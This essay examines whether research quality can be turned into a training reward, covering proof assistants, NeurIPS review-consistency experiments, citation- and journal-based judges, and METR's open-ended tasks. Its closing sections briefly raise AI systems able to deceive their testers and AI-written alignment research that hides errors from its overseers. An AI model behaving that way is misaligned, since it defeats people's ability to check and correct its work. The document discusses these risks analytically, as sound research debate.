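In mathematics, developers can check the correctness of a proof without a judge, though correctness is only one part of its quality. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so developers can use its result as a verifiable reward. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but they don't have to read the proof. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check correctness automatically.

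In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accept that AI can now solve major open problems but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and ideally turned into a textbook chapter. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts will skip this process.

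Their argument describes a failure of robustness. When people wrote the proofs, solving a problem went along with insight, but this may not hold when a policy finds proofs in some other way. A proof assistant gives the same reward to a proof that introduces a widely useful method and to one that checks a million cases. Developers can use a mechanical check to train a model on correctness and a few other measurable properties, such as length, but they need human judgement to reward a proof for explaining why a theorem is true, or to decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

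That judgement may also change over time. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. If Nguyen is right, a reward model fitted to the judgements of today's mathematicians would go out of date.

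### Two committees, one paper

The best evidence on whether experts agree about research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

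| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after seeing reviews | – | 118 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

Committees that accepted papers at random at the 2021 rate would have disagreed on 35% of them. Kappa is therefore about 0.34, slightly below the kappa for physicians marking medical answers. The 2021 figures count withdrawn papers as agreement. Excluding those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%, almost the same as in 2014.

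The committees agreed least on the papers they liked most. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks and other special recognition, and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both.

More discussion would probably not have helped much. After reviewers saw the authors' replies and discussed each paper, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. OpenAI's researchers nearly always agreed on summaries they had discussed, but they had no second group to compare themselves with. The NeurIPS result suggests that discussion can lead a group to agree without bringing it closer to a standard that other experts share.

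Lack of time doesn't fully explain the disagreement either. In a survey from the same conference, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better, even though they knew those papers far better than any reviewer could.

### What this means for preference labels

Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

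The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Leniency cancels out when one reviewer compares two papers, which leaves shared quality and personal opinion in almost equal amounts. If both are bell-shaped, two reviewers who compare the same randomly chosen pair will agree with probability

1/2 + arcsin(0.5)/π = 67%

By the same reasoning, a single reviewer has a 75% chance of picking the paper with the higher shared quality, and the average of three reviewers has an 83% chance. So preference labels from research experts would be about as noisy as labels for everyday chat answers, and a developer could reduce the noise by paying for more reviewers.

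However, adding reviewers would only give a better measure of the part of their judgments that reviewers share, which may not be what the developer wants. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly but still be wrong. Seven years after the 2014 conference, the scores of the 414 accepted papers had no significant correlation with their citation counts (0.05, on a logarithmic scale). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores did receive more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

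The first result is weaker than it looks, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores and a narrow range makes correlations harder to detect. Citations are also a crude measure of worth. The pattern still matters for training, because reviewers could teach a policy to avoid bad proposals, but they would then be comparing proposals that all look respectable, and their judgments are least informative for those.

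### Citations as labels

Developers can also label a piece of research by what happened after someone proposed it. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define a paper's potential impact as its expected citations over all future years. They built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one had significantly more citations, then trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles, abstracts and dates. A prediction counted only if the model picked the same paper in both orders.

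Their best model was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, but the difference could be due to chance. The trained model also scored 83.1% on papers from 2025 and 88.5% at predicting which of two conference submissions had higher review scores. If those reviewers were as noisy as the ones at NeurIPS, even perfect knowledge of the quality that reviewers agree on would predict which paper had the higher average of three scores for only about 83% of random pairs, so the review-score test probably contained mostly clear cases.

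The label measures attention, so a popular dataset can score higher than a deep theorem because it collects more citations. A paper from 2025 has had time to attract only early interest. Tong and colleagues found similar gains when they matched papers by author and institution or by topic, so the model had learned more than which laboratories are famous, though it may still have learned which subjects are fashionable.

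They then used a small version of the judge to train a policy that proposes follow-up ideas. Each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won against the policy's other ideas for the same paper. Three leading language models preferred the trained policy's ideas to the original policy's in 81.5% of cases. When Tong and colleagues used the same small model as the judge but didn't train it on citations, the figure was 73.0%. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on citations, and may reflect a style of proposal that language models prefer. Nobody carried out the ideas, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

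### Journals as labels

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations accumulate over years and depend on prestige and networks. They instead used the standing of the journal that published each article. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers and reduced each article to its research question and theoretical framing. Models had to name the tier from this reduced version, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. The accuracy of the best model for each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

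In management research, people took the same test.

| Who judged 120 management articles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eleven leading language models, average | 31.1% |
| 174 junior researchers, average | 31.7% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, average | 36.2% |
| The same 48, by majority where there was no tie | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The editors agreed on tiers barely more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.047), though they agreed better on the rough order of quality. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage, because journals accept articles partly for their methods and results, which Gong and colleagues had removed. The model had also trained on 4,479 labelled examples, so it could learn which topics and theories each journal tends to publish. Gong and colleagues argue that surface cues can't explain the result, because models without this training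 scored near chance. But an untrained model would also do badly if it had never learned which cues go with which tier. With shortened descriptions, which still revealed the topic, a large fine-tuned model's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, while a small one's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%.

Gong and colleagues describe the tier as a proxy for a field's evaluation, not a true measure of quality. A model that predicts the tier well could help an editor sort submissions, but a policy trained to maximize the predicted tier would learn to propose what leading journals already tend to publish.

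### Experimental results as labels

Benchmark results come closer to a verifiable reward. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can predict which of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, will do better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing. A fine-tuned model that could also search the literature was right 77% of the time. On questions about language processing, it scored 64%, compared with 49% for human experts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) presents a similar dataset with labels from public leaderboards.

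The label has a definite meaning here, and the experts failed because they couldn't tell which idea would win until someone ran the experiment. But the label doesn't measure whether the benchmark was worth improving on, and it exists only for ideas that someone has tried.

An idea nobody has tried may be a missed opportunity or a bad idea. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by language models with the ideas that researchers in four areas pursued. The models matched the community's ideas at only 18% of the human level. In a blinded review, experts rated the proposals below real papers from 2026, with the largest gap on expected success, and gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that those ideas are weaker rather than overlooked. That is plausible, but "expected success"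 is a forecast, and experts would probably also give a low rating to a good idea that their field had overlooked.

### METR's tasks without an answer key

METR, the organisation that compared test results with maintainers' reviews of code, has also tried tasks with no answer key. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 results on public models. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to score. They judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

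Models are improving at such work. METR rates newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design could presumably pass that bar without being good enough to use. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

The two tasks also have different standards. METR's researchers know what they need from an evaluation, so "useful" means useful to them, and they can later run the evaluation to find out whether it is. A score for a philosophical argument can't be checked this way. A model that disagrees with people about an argument may be a worse judge or may have noticed something they missed.

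### Whether judging research is easier than doing it

Jan Leike had earlier assumed that evaluating a result is often easier than producing it. In a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he extended this assumption to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. He conceded that peer review is notoriously inconsistent, but pointed out that reviewing a paper takes hours while writing one takes months. If alignment research is also easier to evaluate than to produce, people could have AI systems do it and check the results.

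John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued the opposite in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). Writing a program that eventually stops is easy because the author can choose a simple one, but a checker must handle any program, and no general method can tell whether any given program will stop. In a 2025 essay, Wentworth raised the same concern about AI-written alignment research, which may look sound to the people who asked for it but contain errors they can't find.

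The evidence supports Leike on effort and on rejecting bad work, because METR's staff could tell that the models' evaluations weren't useful and NeurIPS reviewers could identify weak papers. But on choosing among work that looks good, it supports Wentworth, because the committees mostly disagreed about the best papers and language models greatly preferred Tong's trained policy when nobody knew whether its ideas worked.

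Mathematics suggests a partial answer to Wentworth. A proof assistant rejects any argument that isn't in a form it can check, so it doesn't have to judge every possible argument, and the author has to put the argument in that form. Nobody has an equivalent form for a research direction or a theory of how future AI systems will behave, although written critiques, debate and rubrics are all attempts to break a judgement into smaller pieces that people can check.

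In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual alignment research. Empirical research relies on experiments, such as testing whether a training method makes a model more honest. Conceptual research addresses questions that experiments can't directly settle, such as whether that method would still work on a system able to deceive its testers, so it relies on arguments. Carlsmith expects people to be much better at evaluating empirical research, where they can draw on the ordinary practices of science.

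The benchmark studies fit this distinction, since an experiment settled questions that experts could only guess at. But reviewers still disagreed about NeurIPS papers, which are also largely empirical. Repeating an experiment can show whether a result holds, while reviewers must also decide whether it is new and important. Assessing an empirical paper therefore takes conceptual judgement too, and a developer who rewards only what experiments can check will get sound answers to questions that may not matter.

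Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical research can help with conceptual research, for example by showing which ways of training a judge carry over from questions with known answers to questions without them. Tong and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence: a model trained only on computer science papers also became better at predicting citations in mathematics, physics and other fields, and its overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 76.4%. But the model was still predicting citations in every field. Carlsmith's plan needs a judge trained on questions that experiments can settle to also work on arguments that no experiment can settle, and researchers have no agreed answers to those arguments to test the judge against.
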